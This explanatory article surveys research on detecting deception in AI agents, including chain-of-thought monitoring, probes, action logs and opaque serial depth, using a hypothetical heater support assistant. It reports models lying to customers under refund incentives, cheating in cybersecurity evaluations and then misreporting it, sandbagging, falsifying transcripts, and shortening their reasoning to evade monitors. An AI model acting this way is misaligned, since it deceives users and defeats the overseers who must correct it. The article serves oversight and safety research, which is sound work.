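# Designing AI systems so that signs of deception can be detected

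## What transparency and deception mean in an AI system

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, over and over, what should come next. Companies now connect such models to databases, e-mail and payment systems and let them work as agents, which answer customers, write software or move money with little supervision. An agent can leave people with a false picture of what it did or what it found, and researchers have repeatedly seen this happen in tests. Building for detection means arranging the system so that some trace of the deception reaches the people responsible for it. Transparency, in this sense, is the availability of that evidence to overseers, and it has little to do with how much a company publishes. A neighbouring term is monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing,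 and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government.)

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells electric heaters runs a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant can open internal files, including a quality report about a faulty thermostat that lets heaters from one batch overheat. The company has instructed the assistant to keep refunds low. A customer with a heater from that batch asks whether it has any known fault. The assistant opens the report and answers no.

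Researchers have built similar tests. In a scenario from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), the model plays a supply chain manager who has a report of a 15% defect rate, and a retail partner asks for assurances about the next shipment. A small model that the researchers had trained on flawed mathematics data wrote that it was "essential to downplay the defect rate".

### What counts as deception

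Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because this serves the system's goal or reward. The heater assistant's "no" may not fit that definition. The assistant may have read the entry for a different batch by mistake. Or it may have found no report and hallucinated a clean test certificate, meaning it made one up because such text often follows that kind of question.

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, is harder to classify. Suppose the company tests whether the assistant can find defect reports, and the assistant deliberately fails searches it could complete. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a team led from Peking University, counts this as a form of deception in which the false belief is about the system's own abilities. In practice it needs separate treatment, because the overseer has only a low score and no false statement to check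 against a file.

An AI system can deceive without lying. The grading rules in *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, distinguish honest failure from falsification. An agent that imports eight files out of ten and reports two failures has failed honestly, while an agent that reports importing all ten has falsified its result. Silence counts as concealment only when the agent omits a material fact it knows and the omission would reasonably leave the user with a false understanding. So the heater assistant could say, perhaps truthfully, that every unit passes a safety check before it leaves the factory, and still leave the customer believing something false.

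People disagree about whether a model must "believe" anything in order to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a model deliberately trying to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. This definition is hard to apply. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that current models may not have beliefs and goals definite enough to settle every case. They borrow a scale from the study of animals, in which a stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A heater assistant that reassures every customer in the same words resembles the opossum, while one that denies the fault only to customers who cannot check is closer to the poker player. An experimenter can look for this difference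 by varying what the customer appears to know.

Other researchers try to define deception without attributing beliefs to the system. *AI Deception* defines it by its effects: a signal leads the receiver to a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits the system. Yet the survey's formal version compares the receiver's belief with the system's own, so it still relies on the disputed idea that the system has beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and replaces belief with conduct. An algorithm deceives if it causes someone to act as though a false claim were true but does not itself operate that way. This test requires no theory of machine minds. For example, a heater assistant meets it by filing the customer's unit under the internal defect code while telling the customer that no defect exists.

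However, judging deception by its effects alone can mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. One run in four ends with a trade and a denial, though nothing in the program chose the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of falsehood: denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and confessing to a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. If a model favours the profitable falsehood, the payoff is probably part of the reason. The same comparison could be applied to the heaters by checking whether the assistant denies real faults more often than it reports imaginary ones.

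The most practical answer so far replaces the question of what a model believes with a check that others can repeat. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases, including vehicle recalls. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no business pressure. It then receives a private business objective, but no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer. The researchers score a conversation for deception only if the model answered the earlier question correctly and the customer was entitled to the remedy. Across eighteen models, about a quarter of the scored conversations contained false claims, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to slightly more than half for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

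The check rules out simple ignorance. It is weaker evidence of intent because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a correct answer in a neutral setting may not show what the model treats as true under pressure. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Models may also treat a test as fiction and play a role. These doubts matter less to the heater company than to a theorist, because the company wants to hear about a false denial that its own files contradict, however the assistant's "beliefs" are best explained. But the company does need to distinguish a reflex from intent when choosing a remedy, because ordinary retraining may correct a reflex but may fail against a system that adapts to being watched.

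### How a language model produces text

The program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. These computed numbers are called activations. The program uses the last layer's activations to score every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

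This limits what people can learn by questioning a model afterwards. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from one to ten and reply only "DONE". If token selection is not random up to that point, the model's state is identical in every run. If someone later asks for the number with random selection switched on, the answers can differ between runs, so the model cannot have settled on any of them beforehand. Similarly, if someone asks the heater assistant why it said no, it composes a new explanation, which may or may not match what produced the denial.

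Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves only upwards through a stack of layers during a single pass. A result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. The model therefore has to use text for any calculation that needs more successive steps than one pass allows, much as a person does long division on paper. The text a model writes while reasoning, before or between its answers and actions, is called its chain of thought. Opaque serial depth measures the longest run of successive steps a model can compute without going through text.

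### Two reasons why written reasoning is readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on this feature of the transformer in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about forty authors, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They gave two reasons to expect that people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

One reason a model's chain of thought can reveal signs of deception is that the model must use it as working memory on hard enough tasks. People can by default understand what the model writes there because it learned to write from human text. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, so some of the plan should appear in readable text.

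The other is habit, since models tend to think out loud even on tasks they could complete silently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a simulated trading firm in which a model wrote in its reasoning "I can't admit to acting on insider information" and then planned a misleading report to its manager. Models also can't easily stop thinking out loud. In the 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak noted that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found the same weakness across leading models.

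Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in text. The incriminating part could still stay in the activations. The argument also covers only difficult deceptions. Denying a heater fault takes one short sentence and no working memory, so in the running example the overseer depends almost entirely on the assistant's habit of reasoning in text. The argument from need would apply if the assistant had to keep a false story consistent for months with customers, a retailer and a safety regulator.

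Models write out their reasoning from need or from habit, and both can weaken. Models need to write less as they learn to do harder reasoning in their activations alone, or as developers adopt designs that reason there. The habit weakens when a model writes less or gains more control over what it writes, which can depend on how developers train it. Both changes are under way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI describes as unintended. UK AISI's researchers have tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in their own tests of new models, and *Evidence & Trends in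 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Four places to look for evidence

Written reasoning is only one source of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) lists activations, chain of thought, external actions and messages between agents. For a single assistant, messages count as actions. Stored records should be a separate category, because investigators can make little use of the other evidence once it is gone.

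**Actions** are what the system does, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Here they show that the assistant opened the quality report and then told the customer there was no known fault. This is solid evidence of a contradiction, and it does not depend on the model's account of itself. It does not establish the cause, since an assistant that misread the batch number would have taken the same actions. Customers' own judgment is a poor substitute for a record of actions. For the eleven models that lied most in KnownLieBench, simulated customers who began with low trust caught 72% of the lies told under business pressure alone, and those who began with high trust caught 32%.

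**The chain of thought** can show why the assistant answered as it did. It might state that the batch is on the defect list and that admitting this would lead to a refund. Or it might show that the assistant misread the batch number, which would clear it of deception. If it contains only two bland sentences about being polite, the overseer learns very little.

**Activations** could show whether information about the fault was still present in the model's computation as it composed the denial. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. KnownLieBench tried a related method on two models, using sixteen short eligibility questions. In Qwen3.5-27B, the method could detect whether the customer was entitled before the model began its answer, and the signal fell when the model replied deceptively. The paper treats this result as exploratory and does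 not call the signal a belief, which seems right given that it tested only two models and explicitly instructed them to deny the claim.

**Stored records** preserve the rest, along with the instructions in force and the version of the report that the assistant opened. They also make it possible to compare conversations. One false "no" could be an accident, but it is hard to explain as an accident if the assistant gave the same answer to two hundred owners of the faulty batch while answering accurately about faults that cost the company nothing. This comparison depends on the records being accurate. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside evaluator METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The changes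 were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

### Requirements, monitors and disclosure

A transparency requirement is a testable property that a system must have so that a named sign of deception is available to a monitor. The heater company might set a requirement that an engineer can test in an afternoon: whenever the assistant answers a question about product safety, the system records which files the assistant opened in a log that the assistant cannot change.

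The monitor is whatever reads the evidence and flags suspected misbehaviour. It can be a person or a simple program, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as one advanced model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text. In the heater case, the monitor would compare the list of opened files with the answer the customer received.

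Detecting deception from a system's reasoning requires that the reasoning be legible and that someone monitor it, and either condition can fail on its own. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, OpenAI estimates that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. If that estimate is correct, the agents' reasoning was legible but nobody was reading it. Monitoring can also fail when a system does its reasoning in activations, because the monitor receives only harmless text and raises no alarm. Korbak and colleagues warn against taking the absence of alarms as strong evidence of safety.

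A disclosure policy governs what the developer tells outsiders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies work with third parties on verified reports of how much step-by-step computation their most capable models can do without showing it. These reports would let outsiders compare companies and put pressure on them, but would not make any model easier to interpret. The heater company could likewise publish an accurate account of its assistant's weaknesses and still be unable to find the customer whose thermostat is about to fail.

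## Choosing which signs of deception the system must show

The heater company's engineers cannot build to a requirement that its assistant "make deception visible". They need a list of observable signs and the part of the system where each will be found. Research on language models offers eight main candidates. None of them proves deception, because honest systems produce the same signs for other reasons. A sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often when a system deceives than when it doesn't. One that appears in half of all deceptive conversations and half of all honest ones does not help tell them apart.

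| Sign | Where the evidence sits | What it would suggest | Innocent causes that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that contradicts the tool record | Log of actions, compared with the answer | The system misstated what it did or found | A misread entry; a tool that failed without an error message |
| Reasoning that contradicts the answer | Chain of thought, compared with the answer | The system concluded one thing and told the user another | A late correction; a short answer that leaves out detail |
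| Stated intent to mislead | Chain of thought | A plan to deceive | Role play; an option the model considered and rejected |
| Reasoning that shortens when the model is told it is watched | Chains of thought from paired runs | The system withholds evidence from its monitor | Training for brevity; a side effect of the changed prompt |
| A different answer when the question is put again | Stored conversations | At least one answer did not reflect the system's information | Random token selection; a leading question |
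| Uneven test performance | Test scores | Sandbagging | Harder items; an unfamiliar format; a broken tool |
| Internal activity associated with lying | Activations | The model's computation differs from its computation in honest answers | Fiction; talk about someone else's lie |
| Gaps in the record | Logs and transcripts | Something removed or never saved the evidence | A crash; a privacy deletion; a supplier that withholds reasoning |

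### Reports that contradict the record

A false account of completed work is the easiest sign to check, because software outside the model can record what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests for it. One checks whether a model misreports what it finished or verified in coding tasks. The other sets a task that needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts the final messages that fail to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the unavailable search tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results compare the two models but do not estimate how often ordinary users receive false reports.

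The heater assistant would show the same sign if it told a customer "I have checked the recall list" but the log contained no such lookup. A mismatch can also be innocent, for instance if the database returned an empty page that looked like a clean result.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show how much an overseer loses without a record of actions. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described cybersecurity tasks in which a model must hack its way to a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment, while following written rules. AISI defined cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to the goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked the ones that broke the rules.

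All five models cheated in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve. In that task, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

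AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, and AISI thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. AISI does not treat cheating as proof of deceptive intent, and a denial based on a misreading of the rules isn't deception either. But an overseer who relied on the models' accounts would have missed much of the cheating.

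The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. The models' actions revealed these cases. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The count would exclude any cheating that left no trace in either actions or reasoning. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, has also found agents cheating in evaluations and has built a tool to search old transcripts for it.

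### What written reasoning can add

A log of actions rarely shows why the system acted. When OpenAI compared monitors across a large set of tests, those given only actions and final outputs did far worse than those given the chain of thought.

Stated intent to mislead is the strongest evidence of deception a monitor can find in a model's reasoning. In some of AISI's runs, a model asked itself whether a step would count as cheating and then took it, so the step is unlikely to have been an accident. A passage about lying is weaker evidence if the model doesn't act on it. The heater assistant might write "I could say there is no fault" and then tell the customer the truth. A monitor that flags the passage alone will penalize the assistant for considering an option it rejected, so it should also check whether the answer carried out the plan.

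Reasoning that contradicts the answer needs similar care. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the batch is on the defect list but tells the customer that no fault is known, someone should review the contradiction because it concerns a material fact. Omission is far more common. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Answers normally leave out most of the reasoning behind them, so a monitor that treated every omission as deceit would probably overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

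### Does the reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what caused the answer. An overseer can't observe this directly, since the cause lies in the model's computation. Researchers usually test for faithfulness by introducing a known cause and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If a model switched to C when the hint was present, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful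 reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation was not necessarily an honest one.

Those models are now old, and later results are more varied. Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In cases where a hint influenced the answer, a judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, predicted almost none of the difference between models.

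DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly double its earlier result. Young's suggested explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. A different scoring method raised the average across all twelve models from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same cases. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used, so the heater company should not copy one from a published paper into its own requirements.

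The type of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time, but the rate was 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. If this pattern carries over to customer service, the heater assistant's reasoning may reveal an obvious rule violation more reliably than an attempt to please the customer or stay consistent with its last reply.

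#### When nobody tells the model to hide anything

Many tests of monitoring instruct a model to pursue a secret aim, and the instruction tends to show up in its reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how much this makes monitoring look more effective than it is. They gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail that pushed against the model's usual choice. In one version, the user mentioned in passing that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. In the other, the user told the model to act on that detail and conceal the reason.

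When the detail changed the choice, the monitor caught its influence in 62% of the cases with an instruction to conceal and 16% of those with a passing remark. This was an easy test, because the researchers had told the monitor exactly which detail to look for. Detection varied widely by task. When models chose a software library for a coding job, the monitor caught 94% of the cases with an instruction to conceal and 93% of those with a passing remark.

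When the researchers told the models to base their analysis of the everyday choices on practical factors such as price and convenience, detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant detail still changed the models' choices almost as often as before. The heater company could easily cause the same problem with a well-meant instruction telling its assistant to keep its reasoning to product facts, which might remove any mention of refunds without removing their influence. Its instruction to keep refunds low falls between the two versions of the experiment, because it gives the assistant a motive but does not ask it to conceal anything.

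Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested the argument that models must write down what they can't work out silently. They replaced the passing remark with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to connect several companies to link the airline to the misconduct. For the remarks they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. The need to reason in writing does force evidence into the text, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. Chains of six links were enough for most models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen, which suggests that the protection shrinks as models become more capable. For the Claude models, the monitor read only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic does not supply the full text.

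Some researchers dispute what hint experiments measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, an expert's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C and find arguments that really do persuade it. The written arguments would then be a true but incomplete account. This is a fair objection to treating the acknowledgement rate as a measure of honesty, but the omission still matters to an overseer. The heater company wants to know whether the refund target affected a safety answer, and it can't learn this from reasoning that leaves out the target, even if that reasoning counts as faithful.

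### Signs that appear only when runs are compared

Short reasoning is not suspicious by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for each action how much reasoning to write, if any, and some developers train models to be brief. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) includes compressed reasoning among the changes that make a model harder to monitor, but a model can compress its reasoning without intending to hide anything. The length of the reasoning may be a sign of deception if it differs between two runs of the same task, one with a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning and one without.

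Until recently, such comparisons usually found no clear difference. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of ordinary trials and in 21.8% of trials where they knew they were being monitored, a difference that chance could easily explain. By contrast, The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can reduce detection when told that monitoring is present or directed to evade it, often by writing shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence. A company that runs this comparison should add a control notice of the same length on an unrelated subject, because any added text can change how much a model writes.

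The survey *AI Deception* lists cross-examination and consistency checks among the standard ways to detect deception from outside, but it is easy to read too much into the results. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that models mentioned a hint unprompted in only 20.7% of trials, but confirmed seeing it in 99.4% when researchers asked directly afterwards. The paper takes this gap as evidence of deliberate omission, which goes too far because a model can notice a hint without being influenced by it, and a direct question about the hint invites a yes. When a question is repeated, the answer can also change because of random token selection rather than any motive.

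Repeating the test helps rule out chance. If the heater assistant acknowledges the fault in ten neutral inquiries from staff and denies it in nine of ten customer conversations, chance is a poor explanation. However, a consistent answer can still be dishonest. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having any such goal. When questioned, the model denied the goal convincingly unless the questioner supplied a password.

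Uneven test performance is the main outward sign of sandbagging. The assistant might fail to find defect reports during an official test but easily find similar ones for customers. Test items differ from customer requests in difficulty and format, so the company would need to compare matched tasks before treating the gap as evidence of sandbagging. The absence of a gap would not rule out sandbagging, because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to.

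### Internal activity and missing records

FAR.AI's team built its physics model to show that a system's outputs may contain no evidence of a secret goal. The team still expects strategic deception to leave evidence in the activations, because a system that lies only when it can get away with it has to keep track of the truth. This argument is weaker for reflexive deception. An assistant that reassures customers automatically may never compute anything about the defect, so a probe would have nothing to detect. A probe may also learn the wrong property, such as whether the text is about dishonesty, and react to a customer who complains that a shop lied.

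The eighth sign is missing evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR found transcripts that the agents had altered, so a gap can be serious. Most gaps probably have ordinary causes. For example, AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. For each gap, the heater company's software can record whether the model wrote no reasoning, the supplier withheld it, or staff deleted it at a customer's request. Unexplained gaps would then be rare enough to investigate.

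### From the harmful lie to a short list

A company does better to start from the lie that would cause the most harm, and describe it narrowly enough to check, than to try to collect all eight signs, because it will spend money on some that have little to do with its problem. The heater company's description is that the assistant leads the owner of a heater from the faulty batch to believe that the heater has no known fault, although the files available to the assistant record one. This wording covers true but misleading statements as well as false ones.

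The next step is to work out what must happen for the lie to occur. The assistant has to learn of the fault, either by opening the quality report or by receiving its contents in the prompt, and then send the customer a message. Both events pass through software that the company controls. If the software saves both, the company can always compare the information the assistant received with what it told the customer. The company can't rely on stated intent, because the assistant can lie without writing down a motive.

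A monitor that looks only for false sentences would miss the reply about factory safety checks, which is true but misleading. The monitor should instead check whether the message disclosed the fault recorded in the report the assistant opened. That check would still miss an assistant that never opened the report. Such an assistant might not be deceiving anyone, but the customer would be in the same danger, so the company should also flag any safety answer that the assistant gave without a lookup.

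The company then needs signs that fail independently. Suppose that each of two signs misses one lie in five. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only one lie in twenty-five, but if the same weakness causes all their failures, they miss the same lies and the second sign adds nothing.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* shows that two signs can often be missing in the same cases. The reasoning failed to mention the hint in 1,284 cases. Answers mentioned it about a third of the time overall, so if the two were independent, the answer should have mentioned it in roughly 420 of those cases. It did so in only 48. Checking the answer therefore caught very few of the cases that the reasoning missed, which is unsurprising when the same model writes both.

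The heater company can look for such overlaps by asking which single event would remove each sign. A logging fault would hide the opened file but leave the model's written reasoning, and the log would remain if the model stopped writing its reasoning. A probe reads neither text nor logs, though it can fail in other ways. Signs can also become dependent on each other when the same monitor reads them. FAR.AI's team trained a model whose written excuse led a weaker monitor to accept a bad programming solution, even though the team had warned the monitor about that kind of solution. The heater monitor should therefore compare the file with the answer before it reads the assistant's reasoning, so that a plausible excuse cannot lead it to dismiss a mismatch.

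For this lie, the first priority should be to compare the opened file with the customer's message on every safety question. The second should be to compare conversations, which can distinguish misread batch numbers from a bias towards saving refunds. Staff can use neutral repeat questions and the written reasoning to investigate a flagged case, but they should not clear it just because the reasoning looks harmless. If the company can read the model's activations, a probe is the best next addition because it does not depend on what the assistant writes. Shortened reasoning and uneven test scores should be checked for before release, since neither can be recognised from one customer's conversation.

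## Limiting how much the model can reason out of sight

Several of the signs on the heater company's list exist only if the assistant writes down its reasoning. Nobody can make a model write down everything it computes, but its designers decide how much it can compute between one piece of readable text and the next. A low limit forces the model to write down some of the reasoning behind a long deception, but does little to expose the assistant's one-sentence denial.

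A rough measure of how much a model can reason out of sight is its depth, the number of layers on the longest path information can take without passing through a readable token. In a standard transformer with 30 layers, information goes through each layer once before the model produces a token, so the depth is 30. If the designers run the activations through the same layers four times before the model picks a token, the depth is 120, roughly that of a model with four times as many layers. If they instead feed the top layer's activations back into the bottom layer at every token, the depth reaches 300,000 after 10,000 tokens and has no fixed limit, because it grows with the length of the output.

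Layers are a poor unit for a requirement, though, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, performs more steps in sequence than a simple multiplication does.

### How Google DeepMind defines the depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), measures depth in elementary operations instead of layers. It treats the whole computation as a graph in which each node is one simple operation and each connection carries a number from one node to the next. A node may combine two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or apply a function to a single number. The limit of two inputs matters because neural networks constantly add up thousands of numbers at once. Under this limit, the quickest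 method is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one remains, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds.

The next step is to mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token the model produces. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable nodes that passes through no others. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that could do the same calculation, so an inefficient program doesn't make a model look deeper than it is. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could do almost any calculation in a few steps.

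Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the shallowest circuit's depth, and the model's own program is such a circuit. The algorithm starts at a readable node, traces back through the operations that feed it, stops wherever it reaches another readable node, and adds up the steps along the longest route. It repeats this for every readable node and keeps the largest total.

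Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a limit on the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a cut-off function, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the cut-off, which takes four steps. The output multiplies and again adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes three. These add up to nine steps, so the network's depth is at most nine.

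For Gemma 3, Google's family of downloadable models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, each at its maximum text length. Text length has little effect on the count, and doubling it adds eight steps in the smallest model. Counting by hand takes hours, so the researchers also released a calculator that takes seconds. It overestimates the count by about 28% because it follows the program as written and misses shortcuts.

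They also used the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The model had about 11 billion active parameters and a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. The comparison is loose because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and its calculation assumed a much shorter text.

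These figures are upper limits on what a design permits, and a model may use little of its available depth. They exclude parallel work because, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems, including a standard form of planning, need many successive steps no matter how many processors share the work. A model that must plan in this way has to pass its intermediate results through text. However, the theory describes what happens as problems grow very large, so the heater company can't use it to determine whether a particular lie would fit into 4,490 steps.

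The result also depends heavily on which nodes someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether a person, or a second model, can answer questions about the reasoning from the node alone. The second is based on what training rewarded. A model that learned to imitate human writing at some node probably still writes something like human language there, although heavy training for correct answers can gradually undo this. They admit that neither test defines readability precisely.

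### Redwood Research's rule for readable points

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) turned the test about training into a set of rules. They call their measure NLS depth, short for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth. Most of them work at Redwood Research, which posted an earlier version on its blog in September 2026.

A node counts as readable only if the model's initial training taught it to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images. The node may output only symbols that got their meaning from that training, which rules out invented tokens and extra lists of numbers passed along with the text. A node also doesn't count if someone has changed the model to treat those symbols as another kind of data. Without this last rule, a developer could train a model to translate its activations into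 words and back at every step, producing output that looks like language but works as a private code.

The researchers add a rule against training through tokens, which they think their other rules already imply. Developers train a network by working backwards from its errors and slightly adjusting each number that contributed to them. If they treat a token as another adjustable number in this process, training can reshape it into whatever is most useful to later parts of the network, and it may stop meaning what it means to people.

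A developer can work out NLS depth from the design, the training plan and the way they intend to run the model, all before paying for training. They can't test whether people can follow the model's reasoning until the model exists, and by then abandoning it would be expensive.

The circuit is simpler than DeepMind's. Each gate takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, computing any function of them, and the circuit may have at most 10^26 gates. For a standard transformer this gives a rough formula:

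depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model holds for each token, S is the text length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, a d of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976.

Sheffield and colleagues also count the steps. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each layer takes 73 steps, 45 for attention and 28 for the processing that follows. The other four layers attend to the whole text, so their sums run over 32,768 tokens instead of 512, which adds six steps and brings each layer to 79. Picking the next token takes another 32 steps, mostly to find the highest score among 262,144 candidates. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954 steps.

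DeepMind's bound for the same model is 4,490, more than twice Redwood's. Redwood's gates can do more at once, and its count uses shortcuts such as packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit slot. So a buyer can learn little from a depth figure alone. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret design report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, counting both the same way.

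#### What the measure ignores

NLS depth stays the same if a model's reasoning drifts into gibberish during training, if the developer penalises the model for what it writes in its chain of thought, or if the developer trains it to compress several written steps into a single pass. The researchers chose this deliberately, because a number that depended on such things could not be known in advance. As a result, a model can become much harder to monitor without any change in its NLS depth.

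The measure also counts trivial steps as reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, runs a balancing routine twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run takes about 100 steps. This adds 12,200 steps, although each run handles only sixteen numbers and contains nothing the model learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and would let a company argue for excluding such routines from the count.

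NLS depth is better at detecting changes in how models are designed. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the researchers project that ordinary growth in model size would double it only every three to four years. A design that feeds activations back into the model at every token could multiply NLS depth by thousands in a single release.

### How the main designs differ

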